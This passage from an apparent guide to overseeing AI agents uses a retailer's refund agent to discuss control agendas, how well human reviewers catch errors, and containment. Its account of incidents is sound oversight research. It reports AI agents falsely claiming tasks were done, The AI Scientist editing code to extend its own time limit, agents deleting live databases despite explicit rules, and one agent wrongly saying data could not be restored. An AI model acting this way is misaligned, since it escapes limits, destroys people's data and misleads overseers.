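Tracking does not specify which reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who study cars that can switch between human and automated driving, order reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. Immediate (or proximal) reasons concern the next movement, such as braking now or turning left here. Long-range (or distal) reasons include the plan to get home, the driver's values and the traffic laws of the society she drives in. Someone who uses an agent is roughly in the position of a taxi passenger, who has a destination in mind but no view on each turn. A car can respond perfectly to every immediate reason and still fail a passenger who wanted to get home safely rather than fast. The secretary agent failed in the same way, because each refusal suited the calendar but together the refusals went against the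 leader's commitment to her students.

A system can be under meaningful human control and still do harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have it under full control. Veluwenkamp objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system should track the reasons that count for or against an action, not whatever motivates the person in charge. On his view, a refund agent that carried out a manager's wish to wear customers down would not be under meaningful control. The retailer does not have to settle this dispute, but it should include its obligations to customers in the agenda alongside its own interests.

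Reasons can also conflict without one outweighing the other. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the theory has paid little attention to such cases. For example, a loyal customer who returns a faulty grinder one day late has a claim to sympathy, but customers the retailer refused in the same position have a claim to equal treatment. If these claims are tied, the agent's answer will be arbitrary, however well it understands both. The agenda should either set a default for such ties or send them to a person.

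### How "resolve complaints quickly" goes wrong

Suppose the manager's only instruction had been "resolve complaints quickly". This sounds harmless, and speed is easy to measure as the average time from a customer's message to a closed request.

The agent might settle 9,600 of the month's 10,000 requests in five minutes each, while the other 400 need a clearer photo that customers take two days to send. The average time would then be two hours. If the agent refused those 400 requests immediately, the average would drop to five minutes. If half of the 400 claims were valid, 200 customers would lose $60 each, a total of $12,000 that would appear as a saving in the retailer's accounts. That is twice the value of all the agent's wrong decisions in a normal month.

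Paying every claim without opening the photo would also be quick. The instruction does not distinguish these shortcuts from good service, because it does not define a properly resolved complaint.

An agent that only reads this instruction may never take either shortcut. The risk is greater when somebody uses the measure to train the agent or to choose between versions of it. *AI Agents should not be used as customer service* (2026), a blog post hosted by Bucknell University, lists measures a company might use, including the fewest escalations to humans, the shortest handling time and the lowest share of refunds approved. The post suggests that an agent trained on the last of these could learn which conversations tire customers out until they give up, though it documents no such case. Buyers have particular reason to watch the first measure, because a vendor that advertises a low escalation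 rate may have trained its agent not to ask for help.

### An agenda for the refund agent

A better agenda states what a correct result is and makes speed secondary. The retailer's might read as follows.

- Goal: Decide each request correctly under the returns policy, and tell the customer the decision and the reason. Answer within one working day where this does not make the decision worse.
- Considerations: Count the 30 days from delivery. Treat a missing photo as a gap to fill, not as evidence against the customer: ask for it, and keep the request open for 14 days. If a claim under $60 is still doubtful, favour the customer unless a trigger below applies.
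- Forbidden actions: Do not change the returns policy, this agenda or your own permissions. Do not send one customer's data to anyone else, email customers in bulk, delete records, or close an account for suspected fraud. Do not refund money to anything but the original payment method.
- Spending limits: Wait for approval of any refund above $540, or above $60 if the date is in dispute or the photo is unclear. Without approval, do not pay more than $600 to one customer in 90 days or $25,000 to all customers in a day.
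- Escalation triggers: Hand the request to an employee if the policy does not settle a claim of $60 or more, if the customer reports an injury, disputes a refusal or asks for a person, or if she has already written twice about the same problem. Do the same if the payment system returns an error.
- Log: Record the customer's message and photo as received, the policy clause applied, every tool call and its result, the payment system's confirmation, the name of anyone who approved a step, and the versions of the model and the agenda.

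The two approval thresholds come from the break-even rule for reviews. The daily limit is based on the retailer's volume. If the agent granted all of the roughly 333 requests a day at $60 each, it would spend $20,000, so a $25,000 limit leaves room for a busy day but stops the agent if an error makes it keep granting requests. Writing a limit into the agenda only instructs the model, so the retailer also needs software that blocks payments above it.

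Some triggers have to detect patterns across requests, because the agent handles one request at a time. If refusals for one product rise by 25% in a week, ordinary software can alert the manager. She might discover that the agent is refusing customers who cannot upload photos from their phones, even though each refusal looked justified on its own, as with the students' meetings.

Each trigger also needs a recipient, a deadline and a rule for what happens in the meantime. For a refund request, the agent can hold the refund and tell the customer that an employee will reply by the next day. Waiting is less safe when an agent is halfway through moving a database. The retailer should also check that it has enough staff. If 500 requests a month meet a trigger and each takes ten minutes, employees need about 83 hours a month to handle them.

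The log should rely on the payment system's confirmation because agents can wrongly report success. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. An agent's explanation of its reasoning is also weak evidence. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

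Deciding how much detail to include is harder. The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed argued over whether to give their agents minimal instructions (a goal, the data and the desired output) or maximal ones that also covered the steps and file conventions. Minimal instructions leave the agent to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, while maximal ones take so much effort to write that delegating may no longer save any. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions but cost more to run with maximal ones because it processed more text.

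The biologists also worried that an agent that succeeded with one carefully tuned set of instructions might fail when another scientist worded them differently. The retailer can check for this before launch by running the agent on a few hundred old requests with payments switched off. It should run some of them several times and reword others. If the agent refunds a grinder in one run but refuses the same request in another, the agenda needs a clearer rule or another trigger.

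### Agents that stop to ask

Many agents can also pause and ask for guidance without a written trigger. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones.

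A question is most valuable when the answer applies to many later cases. If the refund agent had asked whether the return window starts at order or delivery, one reply from the manager could have prevented all 60 of the monthly errors caused by misreading it. Asking early also takes less work than undoing a long run based on a wrong assumption.

The timing of a handover also affects customer service. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a study of customer service chats in which an AI agent could pass a conversation to a human. The human preserved the quality of service when the request was beyond the agent's abilities, though the chat took a little longer. But the human often could not repair the damage if the customer was already upset. The refund agent therefore hands over a customer who has written twice about the same problem,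 without waiting for her to become angry.

But escalation cannot depend only on the agent's own questions, because it asks when it is uncertain, and many serious errors don't make it uncertain. The agent that used one fruit fly to stand for the whole group produced a tidy file and raised no doubt about its method. Anthropic's figures count pauses and leave out mistakes that the agent made without pausing. A dishonest customer can also word a false claim so that it looks routine.

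An agent may even treat an instruction to stop as an obstacle to its task. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A rule that depends on the agent's cooperation would have failed in this case. The retailer should let the agent ask whenever it is unsure, but rely on fixed triggers for amounts, recipients and patterns that software can check without the agent.

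### The illusion of control

A written agenda can make a company look more in control than it is. The retailer might have an approved document, a schedule of inspections and a folder of signed reports while the agent behaves as before. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call the result "oversight theatre". They cite research by Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions that the human did not really control.

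Baum and colleagues reply that one can tell a genuine agenda, which gives reasons that bear on real cases, from a fake one, which is a flat list for auditors. Genuine inspection compares patterns in the agent's conduct with those reasons rather than just filing records. The person in charge must also answer for the outcome, whether or not she completed the paperwork. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion, and claim only that it makes the illusion identifiable.

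That is a modest reply, and it helps only if somebody checks. The idea of tracking suggests a test. In a copy of the system that cannot make payments, the retailer changes the return window from 30 days to 20 and reruns old requests. The agent should now refuse requests made on day 25. If it still grants them, the written rule is not controlling its decisions. An auditor can also ask which inspections led to a change in the agenda. The agent makes about 100 wrong decisions a month, so a year of inspections that changed nothing would suggest that nobody was reading the log.

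Neither test shows that the rules are good. Customers may object to a rule that the agent follows perfectly. Baum and colleagues want the people affected to have a say in the inspection, which they note takes formal standing and resources that software cannot supply. Reading logs and revising rules also takes regular working time, and an overseer who has to fit it around a full workload will probably stop doing it properly.

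Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent cannot meet their requirements, its deployer should postpone using it, and they think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems do not meet them. That is a strict standard for an agent that issues small refunds. Instead of postponing the whole project, the retailer can have employees decide the kinds of request on which the agent fails its tests, such as damage claims that depend on a photo.

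## Making human review catch errors

The break-even rule that set the refund agent's approval limits relied on a guess that an employee catches half of the agent's errors. In a large test published in August 2026, people who reviewed a coding agent's actions stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If the retailer's employee does no better, her approval adds little protection, so the retailer needs to know what raises or lowers a reviewer's catch rate.

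### What 1,053 testers stopped

Anthropic wanted to replace Claude Code's default requests for approval with a separate AI-based reviewer that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company compared the two.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

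The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
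|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. This suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to spot, though 116 is a small sample.

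In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself of how well people review, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The planted commands are better evidence because every one should have been refused.

### How far the result carries

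Anthropic tested its own product, and the result supported a change that lets its agents work for longer without interruption. Zhu and Cai list independent replication and a fair comparison among the things that companies' tests of their own systems often lack. Anthropic's comparison was incomplete because the company reported how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped but not how many safe ones each blocked by mistake, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found that the automated reviewer missed significantly more on deliberately ambiguous tasks than Anthropic had reported.

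The testers also had little at stake. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully than someone paid to work in a test environment. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so it is hard to tell whether the study understates or overstates ordinary attention. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way.

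Data from real work show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which people approved each action, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

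People did much better in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer.

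The main difference is probably how often threats appeared and whether people were looking for them. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew their task was to find them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of routine requests. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that 13.6% is a fair estimate for someone clicking through routine requests during other work and too low for someone actively searching for errors.

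### Why reviewers stop looking

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many routine approval requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) identified it as a problem. Reviewers stop reading requests partly because they are tired and partly because approving without reading is usually safe. The refund agent is right 99% of the time, so an employee who approved 100 refunds unread would let through one mistake on average, and she might never hear about it.

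Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect a reviewer who is fresh and paying attention. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured something close to it in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and confidently state the tempting wrong answer to others.

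In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. With it, they scored 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% across all three experiments. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

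Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the system's answer without working one out for themselves. The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled them, because many people give the same wrong answers unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The experiments asked people to solve short puzzles rather than review an agent's actions, but they show that a confident wrong answer can leave people less accurate than having no help.

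Experts defer as well. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested that assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each used an AI agent to analyse data and recommend whether a fictional farm cooperative should extend an advice service to all farms or end it. For each of four choices about method, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would argue for.

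The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned it. Neither option was wrong, so these choices were not errors. The agent also helped with the parts that had right answers. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reported that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The agent's influence is a problem mainly for a company that wants a second opinion. If the returns policy leaves room for judgement, an employee who reads the agent's recommendation first will probably agree with it.

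Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that read X-rays better than two-thirds of the radiologists taking part. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode it when it was confident. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore just replace one kind of mistake with another, so they need to know when the agent is likely to be wrong.

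### The ironies of automation

That knowledge may fade as people rely on the agent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply to AI agents an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening. This leaves them least prepared to step in when the machine fails, which is when they are most needed.

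Reviewing an agent's decisions may erode the skill needed to review them, a problem Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An employee who settled 40 claims a day learned what a cracked grinder looks like and which excuses tend to be false. After a year of approving the agent's decisions, she may have lost some of that skill, and a new colleague may never acquire it.

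The evidence for a loss of skill is growing but still indirect. In *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), the software engineer Osmani cites an Anthropic study of programmers learning a new code library. Those who had AI write the code scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who worked without AI. Those who used AI to ask questions about concepts did about as well as those who worked without it. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who examined patients with AI assistance became worse at spotting problems without it. Neither study followed people whose main job was to supervise an agent.

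One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This difference is real but doesn't rule out learning. However, Anthropic's testers became worse with practice, at least over a period of hours.

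A more reliable agent can be safer overall, even though its errors are harder for a reviewer to catch because they are rarer. Suppose the refund agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, and the employee became so inattentive that the share of errors she caught dropped from 50% to 13.6%. The share of decisions that were both wrong and approved would still fall, from 0.5% to under 0.09%. Bainbridge's argument matters most when a company relies on a person to catch a very damaging error that occurs once in thousands of cases.

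Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers often train models on people's reactions, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The retailer can avoid a small version of this loop by never treating a high approval rate as proof that the agent is working well.

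### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge: she understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what correct work looks like.
- Observation: she can see and interpret the steps and assumptions behind a result.
- Control: she can direct the agent, for example by restricting its tools or forbidding an action.
- Intervention: she can pause, correct, reverse or shut down its work in time.

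Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the makers of the agents they studied focus on intervention, and to some extent control, because a confirmation button is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done.

A case from their fieldwork shows how much knowledge and observation can matter. The biology laboratory asked an agent to label each video frame of a walking fruit fly according to whether one leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked a simple plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the labelling started. He could spot such a problem at a glance, without reading the agent's log.

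The same plot could miss another error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this attaches every label to the wrong frame. The code runs and the lines still alternate, so the result looks plausible. Ryo knew to look for the problem because he understood how the files fitted together. A reviewer without that knowledge could have approved the work, even with the same screen and stop button.

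Anthropic found a similar advantage in its study of coding agents, where people who knew the subject of the task recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. For refunds, knowledge means experience of real claims, and observation means seeing the photo, the delivery date and the relevant policy clause on one screen. Control and intervention mean that the employee can hold a payment and switch off the agent without first asking her manager. She also needs paid time for this work, or she may take the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

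These conditions are necessary but do not guarantee good review, because knowledge and observation only help a reviewer who is paying attention. Anthropic's testers could read the dangerous command in full and refuse it with a click, but most of them approved it.

Ben Green made a related point in 2022, before AI agents were common, when he criticised policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies require, and that the policies can make faulty systems seem legitimate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite him and make the same complaint about agents, that rules list what overseers must do but rarely address whether anyone could do it at each decision.

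### Changing the review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose more than a dozen measures to support overseers. They do not report a trial of the whole set, and the evidence for individual measures varies.

Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions is one of the best-supported measures. Testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up, and users push back on plans far more often than on single actions. A user may reject a plan because she wants something different rather than because she found an error, but the rejection suggests that she read it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a batch. If 40 customers report damage to the same model of grinder, the agent could check their claims and hold the payments until an employee has reviewed the claims together. She might notice that three customers sent the same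 photo, which she would probably miss if the claims arrived days apart.

Reviewers need to check what an agent did, even if they have seen its plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan. The retailer should therefore have a person approve the batch after the agent has examined the claims and before it pays them.

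Another change is to have the reviewer decide first. The employee sees the customer's message, the photo and the policy, records "pay" or "refuse", and only then sees what the agent decided. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own view. Osmani similarly advises programmers to form an expectation before reading an agent's code. He describes approving a 600-line change after a quick scan as ratifying it rather than reviewing it.

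But forming a view first may not be enough. In the causal inference trial, specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent argued for the other option than when it agreed with them. The retailer can deal with this by locking the employee's first answer and sending any disagreement to a colleague who does not know which answer came from the agent. IT之家 reports another suggestion, which is to have the agent present the strongest case for each side. That may suit a disputed claim, but it would add a lot of reading to a simple one.

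Of the methods on this list, only planted test errors, which engineers call canaries, measure the catch rate directly. The retailer inserts a wrong decision into the employee's queue and records whether she stops it. Its software must block the payment even if she approves the decision, just as approving the planted command in Anthropic's study had no effect. The errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as misread dates, because a reviewer who spots absurd errors may still miss plausible ones.

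Estimating an employee's catch rate takes a fair number of planted errors. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 30 planted errors could be off by about 18 percentage points either way, and an estimate from 120 by about 9. At 20 planted errors a month for each employee, reaching 120 takes half a year for one person. A team of four could get there in six weeks, but only for a group average.

Planted errors may also improve the employee's attention, because she learns that errors do turn up. The better results in Wauters's game fit this idea. Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports it more strongly. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often,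 so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show which of them caused the improvement. The retailer can provide feedback more easily than payment, by telling the employee about each planted error as soon as she has made her decision.

Rewarding employees only for the number of errors they catch would be a mistake. In Wauters's game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. An employee rewarded only for catching errors could refuse every doubtful customer, so the retailer should also count wrongly blocked refunds. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might reuse the data to judge performance. Publishing only team averages would reduce that risk, but it would also hide which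 employees need a break or more training.

The fall in the testers' catch rate suggests that rotation and breaks would help, but the evidence is indirect because Anthropic did not test whether a break restores attention. At three minutes per refund, an employee reaches her fiftieth decision after two and a half hours, and she could easily change tasks before then. She could spend part of the day settling claims herself without seeing the agent's answer, which would also maintain her skill and give the retailer independent decisions to compare with the agent's.

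The reviewer should also not benefit from approval. If the customer service manager's bonus depends on how quickly requests close, someone else should review them, or the company should change the bonus.

A second reviewer helps most if it is a different kind of reviewer from the first. Two tired employees looking at the same screen will tend to miss the same things. Ordinary software can check the delivery date and the amount every time, and a separate AI model can compare the photo with earlier claims. People can then concentrate on questions that neither handles well, such as whether a customer's unusual story is believable. In Anthropic's results, the catches mostly overlapped, and the testers added only six to the automated reviewer's 937, which is a reason to test such combinations before relying on them.

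All of this makes approving an action slower and more tiring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Employees who complain that the new procedure is less pleasant may be right, but they may still be catching more errors with it, and their results on the planted errors will show whether they are.

### The refund threshold again

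A review costs $1.50 and the agent is wrong 1% of the time. With a catch rate of 13.6%, a review stops a wrong refund 0.136% of the time, so it pays for itself only on refunds above about $1,100 ($1.50 ÷ 0.00136), compared with $300 earlier. Checking all 10,000 requests would still cost $15,000 a month but prevent only about $800 in losses instead of $3,000.

The threshold depends heavily on which catch rate applies:

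| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | Threshold at a 1% error rate | Threshold for difficult requests (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | $3,000 | $600 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | $1,100 | $220 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers early in a session | $880 | $180 |
| 50% | The earlier assumption | $300 | $60 |
| 66% | Average player in Wauters's game | $230 | $45 |

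None of these figures comes from people checking refunds. A dedicated employee who examines each claim for three minutes should do better than a programmer who clicks "approve" during another task. The agenda's limits of $540, and $60 for difficult requests, are reasonable while the retailer measures the employee's catch rate. If that rate is 13.6%, the limits should rise to about $2,000 and $220, or the review has to improve.

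Improving the review is usually the better choice. Suppose that reviewers who decide first and check the evidence properly take six minutes, twice as long as before, and catch 50% of errors instead of 13.6%. Each review then costs $3, and the threshold falls from $1,100 to $600. On a $1,000 refund, the quick review costs $1.50 and prevents an expected loss of $1.36, while the slow one costs $3 and prevents an expected loss of $5. A company that tells reviewers to hurry through a backlog may end up paying for reviews that cost more than they save.

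An automated check has a much lower threshold because it costs so little. If it cost two cents and caught half of the agent's errors, it would be worth running on any refund above $4. The 89% from Anthropic's study measured how well the software recognised dangerous commands, so it does not apply to refunds. The retailer would have to plant errors to test the automated check too.

### Whether automated review is human oversight

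Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The company argues that automated review protects people better than approval requests they barely read. In its test, people did almost no checking in practice, so removing the human check sacrificed little. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

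*Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, goes further and argues that approving each action was never oversight. It calls a request for permission "a queue people learn to clear". On this view, people exercise oversight by setting limits in advance, having software enforce them and keeping a record of what happens. Automated review would then be a tool of human oversight, if people had set its rules.

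In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions does not ensure safety. But he notes that the automated reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence. In his example, a third-party software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package that steals data. Each step looks like ordinary setup work, and he doubts that any automated reviewer could catch the attack. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

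Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would let software check whatever does not require judgement, as a supplement to human review, because they argue that better tools cannot supply expertise, time or the right incentives. The causal inference trial's researchers warn that if many teams use the same model, its preferences could produce a false consensus and make AI safety reviews less independent.

Part of the dispute is over what "human oversight" means. When an automated reviewer blocks a payment, it stops a failure without any person noticing or dealing with it. If nobody reads the record of blocked actions, tests for actions the reviewer should have blocked, or revises its rules, the company has a useful safety device but no human oversight of those actions. If an employee does these things and has the authority to switch the agent off, the reviewer is part of a system that people oversee, even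 though they approve few individual actions.

A vendor that offers automated review should therefore not describe it as a human in the loop. The lack of a human may not matter much for small refunds, where a good automated check would probably be safer for the retailer than an exhausted employee. It matters a great deal when the retailer is closing a customer's account over suspected fraud, because the customer may want a person who can consider her explanation and change the decision. Automated review doesn't provide that, even if it catches most errors.

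## Limiting and undoing the damage when an agent fails

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to stop it. No reviewer catches every error, so a deployer also needs containment, meaning measures that limit how far a failure spreads and how long it lasts.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The day after the incident, its founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

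On Friday 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where the company tests changes. The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and, without being asked to delete anything, set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

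To do this, the agent needed an API token, a key that lets one piece of software give commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete stored data. The agent then sent a single delete command, which erased the live database. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. But the volume had the same name in staging and in the live system, according to Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

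Railway's software carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the backups disappeared from view along with the data. The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

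Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that the company also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster.

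Several limits could have prevented the loss or shortened it:

| What happened | A limit that could have helped |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix a login problem by deleting storage | Software that sends every deletion to a person |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping keys where the agent can't read them |
| A token for managing web addresses could delete a database | A token that works only for that job, or only in staging |
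| The command reached the live system | Separate accounts for staging and live systems |
| Railway deleted the data immediately | A waiting period, or confirmation through a channel the agent can't use |
| The backups seemed to vanish too | Backups in another place, under another login |
| Recovery took two days | A rehearsed recovery plan with a named contact at Railway |

Any one of the first five could have saved the live database. PocketOS did have written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. The agent later quoted those rules and listed how it had broken them. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

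Crane says every Railway token in effect gives complete control. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. On either account, the easiest option gave PocketOS a token with far more power than the job required.

### The Replit deletion

The 2025 incident described earlier, in which an agent ignored a freeze on changes, happened on Replit, a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app there when the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr, the agent had already received eleven warnings in capital letters.

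PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent got past it with a stray key. Lemkin's test and live versions shared a single database, so there was no barrier between them. SaaStr admits it had never considered this possibility. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he tried it and recovered the data. Replit responded by giving apps separate development and live databases and keeping its agent in the development one by default.

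### Limits on what the agent can reach

Narrow permissions are the most dependable limit because they apply no matter what the model outputs. A refund agent's payment key, for example, should allow refunds only on existing orders, up to the price paid and to the original payment method. Neither a bad decision nor a forged message could then send money to a stranger's account. The drawbacks are that somebody has to create and renew separate keys, and that the agent will sometimes be unable to finish a legitimate request that a broader key would have allowed.

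An access key with narrow permissions gives little protection if the agent can find one with broader permissions. The retailer should search the files and messages its agent can read, move any keys to separate storage, and prefer keys that expire quickly.

Separate test and live environments let people experiment without putting customers' data at risk. They cost money to run, and test data never quite matches real requests, so some faults appear only in live use. The two environments also need different logins, because an agent can mistake one for the other. In a July 2026 case that a developer described on Reddit, Claude Opus 5 had direct access to the live database of his personal website. Antipov (2026) explains in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the agent ran a command for comparing versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties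 first, and the agent gave it the live one. This wiped all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the contents.

The case shows why banning dangerous commands by name isn't enough. A list of forbidden commands would probably include "delete" and "reset", but might well leave out one whose name suggests a harmless comparison. A ban is still easy to add and worth having. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro block commands that delete a folder and everything inside it, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic page about its customers. Prisma, which makes the database tool in the Reddit case, has gone further. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool's new version has no reset command and no scratch database.

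Read-only access would have prevented the wipe, whatever command the agent ran. Replit's agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, which can lag slightly behind the original. The refund agent could look up orders the same way, but it still has to issue payments and edit records. Those permissions need other limits.

### The most a failure can cost

A simple bound shows what those limits are worth. Let *r* be the greatest number of actions the agent can take in an hour, *v* the most that one action can lose, and *t* the number of hours until someone or something stops it. The agent can take at most *r* × *t* actions in that time, and each loses at most *v*, so

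loss ≤ *r* × *v* × *t*.

Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent grant every request, and people who notice submit many false claims. If the agent pays 200 refunds an hour at $60 each and runs for two hours, the retailer loses up to 200 × $60 × 2 = $24,000. With a cap of 50 refunds an hour and a stop after 30 minutes, the most it can lose is 50 × $60 × 0.5 = $1,500. The cap and the earlier stop each divide the maximum loss by four, so together they divide it by 16.

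The agenda's daily limit of $25,000 would not have stopped the two-hour failure, because the loss falls just below it. A daily limit has to allow for busy days, so the retailer also needs an hourly one. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent handles about 14 an hour on average, or 42 if every request arrives within an eight-hour day. A cap of 50 requests an hour would therefore seldom delay anyone. If 120 requests arrived in one hour after a holiday, the last customer would wait less than two and a half hours.

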